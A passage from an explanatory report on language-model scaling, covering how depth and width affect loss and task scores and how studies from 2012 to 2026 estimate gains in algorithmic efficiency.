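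For language models, the premise that shape matters little holds up well as a claim about loss. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues and by Dey and colleagues, the reported penalties were below 4 percent at aspect ratios as low as 4 and as high as 715. The premise fails for models with only a few layers and is uncertain for very deep models with many billions of parameters.

### Other data and other designs

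The same shape may not suit every kind of data, even though the optimum for language is flat. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers at OpenAI on images, video and generated math problems. At fixed N, the best aspect ratio was about 5 for images and math, compared with about 100 for language in the earlier study. The split of each layer's parameters between attention and feed-forward parts did not cause the gap for math, because the math models used the same split as the language models. Henighan and colleagues used a ratio of about 10 for most of their later runs on all three kinds of data.

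The effect of shape can be much larger on problems that require planning. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) tested transformers that plan routes. A model with 9 million parameters and 42 layers of width 128 outperformed two models with layers of width 512, one with 6 layers and 21 million parameters and the other with 12 layers and 41.5 million. The number of parameters alone was a poor predictor of performance. A single scaling law based on total size had an error of about 34 percent, while separate laws for depth and width had errors below 10 percent.

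Even for language, the best shape can depend on the design of the layers as well as on the training recipe. *Depth Memory* (2026) proposes a modified transformer and compares it with other designs at 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. At the smaller size, the new design worked best at moderate aspect ratios. At the larger size, its perplexity fell steadily as the model became deeper, while a competing design stopped benefiting from depth because its training became less stable.

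### Equal loss with unequal abilities

Many abilities matter for predicting only a few tokens, so they hardly affect the average loss. Suppose one token in a hundred requires several steps of reasoning, and model A gives the right token a probability of 0.5 there while model B gives it 0.25. B's loss on these tokens is 0.69 nats higher, but this raises its average loss by only 0.007 nats. If B's loss is 0.007 nats lower on the other 99 percent of tokens, perhaps because it has memorized more facts, the two models have the same average loss even though A would answer many more reasoning questions correctly.

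Shape could plausibly produce such a difference. Layers run one after another, so a deeper model can carry out more steps, while a wider one can process more information in each step. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, could widen the difference, because its success depends on what a model has stored internally as well as on its current predictions.

In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of shape in more than 200 transformers with 5 million to 30 billion parameters. The models used Google's T5 design, in which an encoder reads a text with some passages removed and a decoder fills them in. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on 17 language tasks, including the SuperGLUE collection. Pretraining loss depended mainly on size and hardly on shape, as in the 2020 study. On SuperGLUE, however, the strong correlation between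 size and performance largely disappeared among models within a hundredfold range of sizes.

The table shows three of the deeper alternatives they recommended, each beside a standard T5 model.

| Model | Layers in encoder and in decoder | Parameters | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 223 million | 1.752 | 69.8 |
| Deeper Small | 24 | 193 million | 1.783 | 71.1 |
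| Large | 24 | 738 million | 1.605 | 76.0 |
| Deeper Base | 36 | 621 million | 1.626 | 75.6 |
| XL | 24 | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 78.0 |
| Deeper Large | 36 | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 79.3 |

The deeper version of Large had fewer than half as many parameters as XL and a higher loss, but it scored higher after fine-tuning. It also did better on the two other sets of tasks.

These differences are small, though, and may be partly due to chance. Versions of the Small model with 20 and 22 layers had the same pretraining loss, but their SuperGLUE scores differed by 1.2 points, nearly as much as the gap between XL and the deeper Large. On another set of tasks, the 20-layer version did better. Tay and colleagues found a larger, more convincing gap when they cut the XXL model to 12 layers. It predicted text better than a 32-layer version of XL but scored 76.5 on SuperGLUE, while the XL version scored 79.9.

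The standard T5 models are also an unusual baseline. XL has the same width and number of layers as Large, and most of its extra parameters are in feed-forward parts whose inner layer is 16 times as wide as the rest of the model. In XXL, the inner layer is 64 times as wide. These models may have done poorly because such wide feed-forward parts are a bad use of parameters, not because depth is always better. Tay and colleagues found that adding layers stopped improving efficiency at around 32 to 36 layers.

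Later evidence from models without fine-tuning suggests a weaker effect. The experiments of Dey and colleagues happen to include two models with 1.5 billion parameters and nearly equal losses. One had 32 layers, used α = 0.5 and reached 2.326 nats, and the other had 179 layers, used CompleteP and reached 2.330. Despite the fivefold difference in depth, both had an average accuracy of 54.3 percent on the downstream tests, with a standard error of 0.3, although individual tasks could still have differed.

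*Gemstones* supports the same conclusion. Although its models varied widely in shape, a single curve predicted their average benchmark error from their loss quite accurately. The scatter around the curve was greater than in an earlier study, and the team attributed this to the wide range of shapes. The stronger effect in the T5 experiments may have come from fine-tuning or from the design of those models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes more generally that task results are often noisily related to parameters, data and compute.

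Average scores may also hide effects on particular abilities. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested whether models can combine familiar parts in new ways, such as known words in unfamiliar sentence structures. After fine-tuning on four such tasks, deeper models generally did better than shallower ones. Adding the first few layers gave most of the benefit, and on several tasks performance soon stopped improving. According to the study, deeper models may also have lower pretraining loss, which could itself improve the results. The findings are therefore clearer evidence against very shallow models than for very deep ones.

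Another experiment shows that wide and deep models can differ internally. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) started from a model with 12 layers of width 768 and either widened it to 1,152 or deepened it to 18 layers. The extra layers lowered the loss more per added parameter, but the extra width had a much larger effect on a measure of how well parts of the model can replace one another. The experiment did not test shape at fixed size, because the two larger models had different numbers of parameters. It still shows that loss leaves out a good deal about how a model works.

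### Shape, speed and memory

A model's shape affects the machine time it needs much more than it affects its loss. Narrow, deep models can leave much of a large processor idle because their layers must run in order. In *Gemstones*, the worst shapes needed at most 55 percent more operations than the best ones to train to a given loss, but 210 to 358 percent more GPU hours. Wider models usually needed fewer GPU hours to reach the same loss, even though deeper models usually needed fewer operations.

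The size of this effect depends on the hardware and software. The Gemstones team split each layer among several processors, which suits wide models. They did not use pipeline parallelism, in which different processors handle different layers, and warned that their results might not carry over to systems that do. In the T5 experiments, the 24-layer Small model trained at the same speed as Base with slightly less compute. But the 36-layer Base model used 15 percent less compute than Large and still trained more slowly, completing three steps per second compared with Large's four.

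Speed also matters when people use a model. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes small language models designed for low latency, the delay before a model delivers its output. Over a wide range of depths, deeper models were more accurate for their number of parameters, though the gains diminished. For a given latency, however, there was a best depth, beyond which the delay from more layers outweighed the gain in accuracy. When more latency was allowed, the best model was deeper relative to its width.

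Memory limits can favor either wide or deep models. Training requires storing intermediate results in proportion to layers × width. *Index SLM Technical Report* notes that deeper models therefore need more memory at the same number of parameters. A model with four times as many layers and half the width needs twice as much. But a device with little memory can load one layer at a time, and narrow layers are easier to fit. Dey and colleagues give this as a reason to build deep, narrow models. With CompleteP, a developer could reduce the aspect ratio of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 62 to about 12 for such a device, and its loss would rise by no more than 1 percent.

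## Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2012

Developers have changed many things besides model shape since 2012. Researchers estimate the combined effect of these changes by comparing models from different years and calculating how much less compute the newer ones needed for the same result. Their estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from less than a factor of 2 to a factor of 60. Even the lowest rate compounds to about 200-fold in ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress comes from compute and not from algorithms. But the estimates measure different things, and some rest on very little data.

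### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute an old method would need to match a new one. It can also measure the combined effect of many improvements. Researchers often multiply the gain by the compute actually used to get "effective compute", the amount the old methods would have needed to match the result.

This definition leaves open the scale at which to measure the gain, which affects the result when an improvement depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses newer methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its 2026 model. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain is a factor of about 3.3. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and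 the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain would be only 2.5. The larger figure includes a benefit that appeared only because the company also used more compute. Davidson guesses that companies arrive at the rumored gains of tenfold a year by measuring at the larger budget.

Outsiders usually can't do this calculation because they don't have the scaling curves for a company's old methods. They have to infer the rate from existing models, which they do in two ways.

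One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a score and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. If that minimum falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in 18 months, efficiency has improved by a factor of 10^(12/18), or about 4.6, per year. This method requires few assumptions, but only a handful of models set records at any one score, so a single unusual model can change the estimated rate a great deal.

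The alternative is to fit a formula to all the models at once. In its simplest form,

performance = k × log₁₀(C) + g × year + constant.

Here k is the number of points gained from ten times the compute, and g is the number gained each year at constant compute. A year of progress is then worth a factor of 10^(g/k) in compute. The difficulty is that compute and the date have risen together, so the data do not pin down k and g separately. Suppose the scores of leading models rise by 14 points a year while their compute grows fourfold, which is 0.6 powers of ten. Then g = 14 − 0.6k, and the yearly gain is

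10^(14/k − 0.6).

The estimated gain is 2.5 times a year if k is 14, 6.3 times if k is 10, and 25 times if k is 7. Halving k from 14 to 7 therefore raises the estimate tenfold, with the same models and the same scores.

Both methods also count better training data as a gain in efficiency. Anson Ho therefore calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer and prefers "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research organization Epoch AI. The difference could be large, since Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, credit data with most of the gains in their small experiments.

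### AlexNet-level accuracy with 44 times less compute

In May 2020, four months after the scaling paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, the latter also a co-author of that paper, published a study of efficiency in image classification. They measured the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the study, reporting that Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open-source models and found that the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44. Over seven years, that is a factor of about 1.7 a year, or a halving roughly every 15 months.

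Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent model at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. That is an efficiency gain of nearly a factor of 4 a year, so the rate of improvement depended heavily on the task.

The two OpenAI results are consistent with each other. Kaplan and colleagues varied scale while keeping methods nearly constant, whereas Hernandez and Brown compared different methods at a fixed level of performance. The scaling curve for one generation of methods can be smooth even if the next generation's curve is much lower.

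Re-implementing the models takes a lot of work, but it removes a lot of guesswork about how much compute each one used. However, the measurement uses AlexNet's accuracy as its target, which was low by 2019 standards, so it would hardly reflect an improvement that helps only larger, more accurate models. A later statistical study of image classifiers, which Ho and colleagues also summarize, found that compute needs had halved every nine months.

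### Language models up to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the same statistical approach to text. They collected more than 400 language models that someone had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. For 231 of them they knew the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They then adapted the Chinchilla formula,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

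in which N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. In their version, N and D each grow by a fixed percentage a year even if the developer changes neither. A model from 2020 thus behaves like a somewhat larger model from 2018 trained on somewhat more text. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up. If effective parameters and effective data both doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8.

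They compared about 90 versions of this formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The version they chose has no floor, because their data could not determine one. With it, they estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.7 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gives a halving time of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

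Ho and colleagues extrapolated from these rates to a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The total depends heavily on the rate. Over ten years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000-fold, while the two ends of the confidence interval give about 340-fold and 100-million-fold. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. They also warned that the figure does not show that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a very large old one, because some improvements do little at small scale.

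In a separate fit, Ho and colleagues allowed transformers to differ from the other architectures. Transformers' loss was 4.6 percent lower, a difference that would look small on a graph like those of the 2020 shape tests. They estimated that this reduction was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (interval 3.3 to 46) at the scale of the largest models, or nearly two years of average progress. They did not control for the length of the test context. Since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in the 2020 experiments came from tokens late in the context, a test on longer texts would probably have given a larger figure.

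They estimate that algorithmic progress was slightly faster after about 2018 than before. If the transformer had removed the last big obstacle and left only small gains, progress should have slowed. The evidence is weak, however, because they had few models from before 2017 and could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

### The share that came from scaling

The same study found that scaling contributed more than algorithms did. Training compute doubled about every six months, growing roughly a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, while algorithmic efficiency improved 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in training compute accounts for 58 percent of the growth in effective compute.

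Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the perplexity of leading models falls from 100 to 30. Scaling alone would have brought it to 40, and better algorithms alone to 70. If scaling comes first, it accounts for 60 points and algorithms for 10. If algorithms come first, they account for 30 and scaling for 40. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which gives scaling 50 of the 70 points and algorithms 20, or 29 percent. The table shows the result for several real pairs of models.

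| From | To | Scaling of parameters and data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

The row for the LSTM and the transformer attributes only a fifth of the gain to algorithms, which is odd because the two models differ in architecture. The fitted formula includes the date but not the architecture, so the transformer is counted as two years of average progress, regardless of how much the new architecture helped.

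The 95 percent in the last row likewise comes from OpenAI's decision to train a much bigger model about a year later. If a developer had kept the same budget for that year, all of its improvement would have come from algorithms. These shares reflect how fast developers scaled up, and they support the view that scaling contributed more than algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They don't measure how much a developer would lose by ignoring algorithms.

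### Benchmark scores and faster rates

Loss on Wikipedia text doesn't capture the improvements developers make after pretraining, which were substantial by 2025. Ho and other researchers therefore switched to benchmark scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no single one covers a long period. The team used a statistical model to place all the benchmarks and AI models on one scale, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

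The sixfold figure depends on k, the number of points gained from extra compute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, an essay from the same month, points out that the team estimated k from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. The team acknowledged that much of its uncertainty came from this estimate. In an appendix, it also tracked the least compute needed to reach each score and found yearly gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of around 10.

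The essay's author thought that simpler method was better and applied it to models from 2023 to 2025. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute figures came from Epoch AI's database. The table shows six of the thresholds.

| Score | Models that set a record | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 times |
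| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1 times |

The median gain across all thresholds is 16-fold per year. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57-fold, which the author rounded to 60, but this average is sensitive to extreme rows such as the one for a score of 45.

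A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a big improvement. The author reran the analysis without them and got estimates of 16 and 44 times a year. The commenter then withdrew the claim, but remained worried about how widely the method's results vary and still thought the estimate was too high. Newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks, or to test questions that leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which the training figures don't include. The commenter did agree that 3 times a year was too low, and forecast a 13-fold fall over the next year, while the author forecast a 20-fold fall.

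"This kind of progress" refers to how fast developers catch up with the best models, which differs from how fast the best models improve. Once a model has reached some level, other developers know it is possible and can train smaller models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, while the catch-up essay included them. The rate at the frontier could therefore be much lower than the catch-up rate of 16 to 60 times.

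*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three studies with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but argues that the similarity is a coincidence. Two of the studies concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running a model, which fell mainly because developers distilled their best models into small ones.

In his review for Epoch AI, Ho found error bars on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that ran from 1.1 to 300 times. His own best guess, with post-training included, was 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate lay between 2 and 50, though he said his answer could easily change. He was bothered that a tenfold yearly gain would make the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs look fairly similar. He suspects that better data, and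 improvements that grow with scale, explain most of the difference.

### When better-funded developers have better algorithms

A formula that contains only compute and the date treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption could badly distort the estimates. If the laboratories with better algorithms also have more money, the fit cannot separate the effects of the two on model quality.

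A small extension of the earlier formula shows how this works. Let algorithms improve by a factor G a year and typical budgets by a factor M. Suppose that a developer with x times the typical budget has algorithms that are x^ρ times as efficient as the typical ones. With ρ = 0.2, for instance, a tenfold budget goes with algorithms that are about 1.6 times as efficient. In large samples the fit will then give a yearly gain whose logarithm is

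(log G − ρ × log M) / (1 + ρ).

If algorithms improve threefold a year while budgets grow fourfold, the fit gives a factor of 2.0, because k includes part of the effect of good algorithms and so overstates the effect of compute. If rich developers instead have worse algorithms, because they can afford to be wasteful, ρ is negative. With ρ = −0.2, the same formula gives 5.6.

The bias can therefore go either way. Ho, discussing how the criticism applies to one of his own papers, wrote that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his estimate and called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". At a ninth of the exponential rate, a gain of 2.83 times a year would be only 1.12 times a year, or about threefold in a decade. In that case, the view that compute accounted for nearly all the progress would be close to the truth.

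Tracking the least compute for a fixed score does not avoid the problem. Grok 3 was the first model in the catch-up data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with an estimated tenth of the compute. The gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies, since, as the essay's author noted, algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

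Comparisons within one company are less exposed to this criticism. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models that efficiency grew 2 to 5 times a year. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and beat it on most tests. Part of that lead came from training the newer model to reason at length before it answers, but the two models were already very close before any such training in the catch-up essay's comparison.

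Each company may have trained its newer model partly on the outputs of stronger ones, so these cases do not isolate the effect of algorithms in the narrow sense. But they make a rate of 1.12 times a year look much too low for software progress as a whole. The criticism also does not affect the 44-fold gain for image classifiers, because Hernandez and Brown trained the old and new designs themselves. It does leave no basis for confidence in any particular number from the statistical fits. Training old and new methods side by side is a safer way to measure a gain.

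### Kaplan's view in 2026

Companies could answer much of this from their own records, but they seldom publish them. In November 2026, Pachocki released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan, who had co-led the 2020 scaling study, responded with Anthropic's in December. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, while compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

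His main evidence was an upper limit on compute. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

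GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, so a model below the limit used at most 320 times as much, which is growth of 2.6 times a year. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year, it would have increased about 4,000-fold over those six years. When compute grows 2.6 times a year, an algorithmic gain of 2.83 times a year accounts for 52 percent of the growth in effective compute, and a gain of 10 times a year accounts for 71 percent. Kaplan's statement can therefore be right for recent years even though Ho and colleagues found that scaling played a larger role up to 2023. The yearly gain from algorithms need not have changed much, as long as the compute used in a single run grew more slowly.

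A limit on compute rules out larger training runs as the source of an improvement, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from algorithms and how much from data.

The second half of Kaplan's statement concerns a different use of compute. Laboratories need it for experiments, for generating synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, as well as for the final run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

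labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

On those assumptions, progress is about 2.8 times as fast with ten times the research compute and the same amount of labor. The exponents are guesses, but the model shows how a company can depend on a huge stock of chips even if no single training run uses most of them.

### What pretraining loss can separate

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so comparing it with the scores of finished models gives an idea of how much the later training added. The table lists the loss beside AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Losses are comparable only within a company, since OpenAI measures its losses on text from its own codebase.

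| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the index rose 22 points. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on loss would therefore show almost none for that period. Kaplan also pointed to GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

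A pretraining loss curve without compute figures cannot show why the loss fell. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models. The models' pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

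A sudden improvement in algorithms probably does not explain the whole break. If loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, one year at the new pace brings as many doublings as seven years at the old one, so effective compute that had been growing tenfold a year would have to grow more than ten-millionfold. A one-time catch-up is more plausible. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute within a few months. If so, larger runs and better algorithms arrived together, and the curve does not show how much each contributed. More code in the training data could also have lowered the loss on OpenAI's codebase.

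Anthropic's figures fit an explanation specific to OpenAI. The loss of Anthropic's released models fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by roughly 0.025 a year from then until Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn of 2026. The rate rose by between a third and a half, far less than OpenAI's. The loss of Anthropic's unreleased models fell faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three models over three months are too few to establish a new trend.

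## Which changes produced the efficiency gains

Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress give a total but don't show which changes produced it. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs side by side to try to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the period up to 2023. Most of the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. They attribute most of the total to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and to the correction of the 2020 paper's rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. Both changes appear to produce larger gains in larger training runs.

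### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it contributed. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and tried several learning rates for each version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest that all of them could reach.

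| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each part of a layer | Normalization before it | 1.87 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | AdamW, a variant of Adam | 1.67 |
| Fixed wave-like position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Standard layer normalization | RMSNorm, a simpler version | 1.09 |
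| Inverse-square-root learning rate decay | Cosine decay | under 1.05 |

Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep their size steady, and a position encoding gives the attention heads each token's position in the text. The schedule had a tiny effect, which agrees with what Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020.

Combining these changes produced a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. The team built a "Retro Transformer" with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule. The modern transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as this version, while the product of the separate gains is 3.55. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while the product is 21.7. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four smaller changes, because the switch from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both the measured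 gain (7.9 / 1.33) and the predicted one (21.7 / 3.55).

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Replacing one part of a well-matched design can therefore exaggerate that part's contribution. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since comparing individual training curves instead of fitted lines gives 2.7 rather than 1.33 for the modern transformer against the Retro version.

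Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so the team took rough values for them from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token; up to 3 for better datasets; and about 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these values and 7.9 together gives about 76, still 290 times too small to explain a gain of 22,000.

### A gain that grows with compute

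The missing factor could come from scale-dependent improvements. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained each kind of model at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 nats. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

At a loss of 5.3 nats, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At 4.4 nats it needed 29 times as much. This growth follows from the exponents, because the gain is proportional to

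C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39,

where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Between the two thresholds the transformer's compute grows roughly 27-fold, which multiplies the gain by 3.6 and takes it from 7.9 to about 29.

The post-2017 changes to the transformer hardly affected the exponent. By the same formula, the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would increase their combined gain by a factor of less than two over five orders of magnitude of compute. Using AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum also made little difference to the exponent, although it made training more stable.

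The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the changes in the ablations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

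This equals a gain of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the team says data selection, tokenizers, many untested small improvements and errors in the exponents could explain the gap.

The first version of the study, from November 2025, came closer to the 22,000-fold estimate. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites a total of over 20,000-fold from it, at 10²³ FLOP, and MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also refers to an extrapolation to 2025 compute. With the current exponents, moving from 1.3 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP roughly doubles the total, so the higher compute budget explains only part of the difference between the versions, and the rest must come from revised measurements.

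The gains are much smaller at small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies for a decade.

### Progress relative to which model?

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, its growth rate depends on which older model it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

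The 63 percent comes entirely from growth in compute (C), which the team assumes is 4.1-fold a year. If the gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.33 (using the Retro Transformer's exponent) or C^0.39 (using the modern one's), it rises by 59 or 73 percent a year, even if nobody invents anything during those years. The growth rate correctly describes how much more compute an LSTM would need to keep up, but it doesn't measure how much researchers improved on the previous year's methods.

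Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this effect explains much of the exponential trend found by Ho and colleagues. He says their method repeatedly counts a one-time switch, made around 2018, as new algorithmic progress. A commenter replied that the data after 2018 include many transformers of different ages and sizes. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should in principle show no progress among them.

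That objection seems right for a dataset with enough variety. But Ho and colleagues pooled LSTMs and transformers in their main fit and gave them the same exponents, and later models tended to use more compute, so their data may not separate the two effects well. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives Byrnes some support, concluding that many past pretraining improvements lowered the loss more at larger amounts of compute.

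### How reliable is the LSTM comparison?

The largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. At 40 tokens per parameter, the formula 6ND gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for training the transformer and 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. The 2023 estimate extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls "heroically extrapolating". Even the 29-fold gap appears to involve some extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted line reaches 4.4 nats only at roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP.

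Small changes in the exponents greatly change the total gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The finding that a few changes dominate is therefore more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

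The LSTMs also consisted mostly of embeddings. The largest had a single layer of width 384. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its embedding table had 19.3 million parameters and its recurrent layer about 1.2 million. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters were outside the embeddings. The recurrent layer of a one-layer LSTM has more parameters than the embedding table only above a width of about 6,300, and the loss might fall at a different rate there. The team also tried two-layer LSTMs, which had a higher loss at every size and a lower exponent.

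The comparison may also depend on how well each architecture was tuned. Gundlach and colleagues followed an older LSTM recipe that includes dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent memorization. Removing dropout lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. On the LSTM's scaling curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, a factor as large as the transformer's whole advantage at a loss of 5.3. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, but they acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might find settings that make LSTMs scale better. Researchers have spent years finding such settings for transformers.

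The short texts in these experiments could instead bias the result against the transformer. The models saw sequences of only 128 tokens, whereas the LSTMs in the 2020 study fell behind mainly on later tokens in contexts of 1,024, so longer contexts would probably have favored the transformer more. However, the LSTM's training backpropagated errors through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made it harder for the LSTM to learn longer connections even within the short sequences.

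Droppo and Elibol also found a higher exponent for transformers in their study of speech, though the difference was smaller. This gives some independent support for the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured its size at anything close to the scale of a 2023 model.

### Other estimates of the smaller changes

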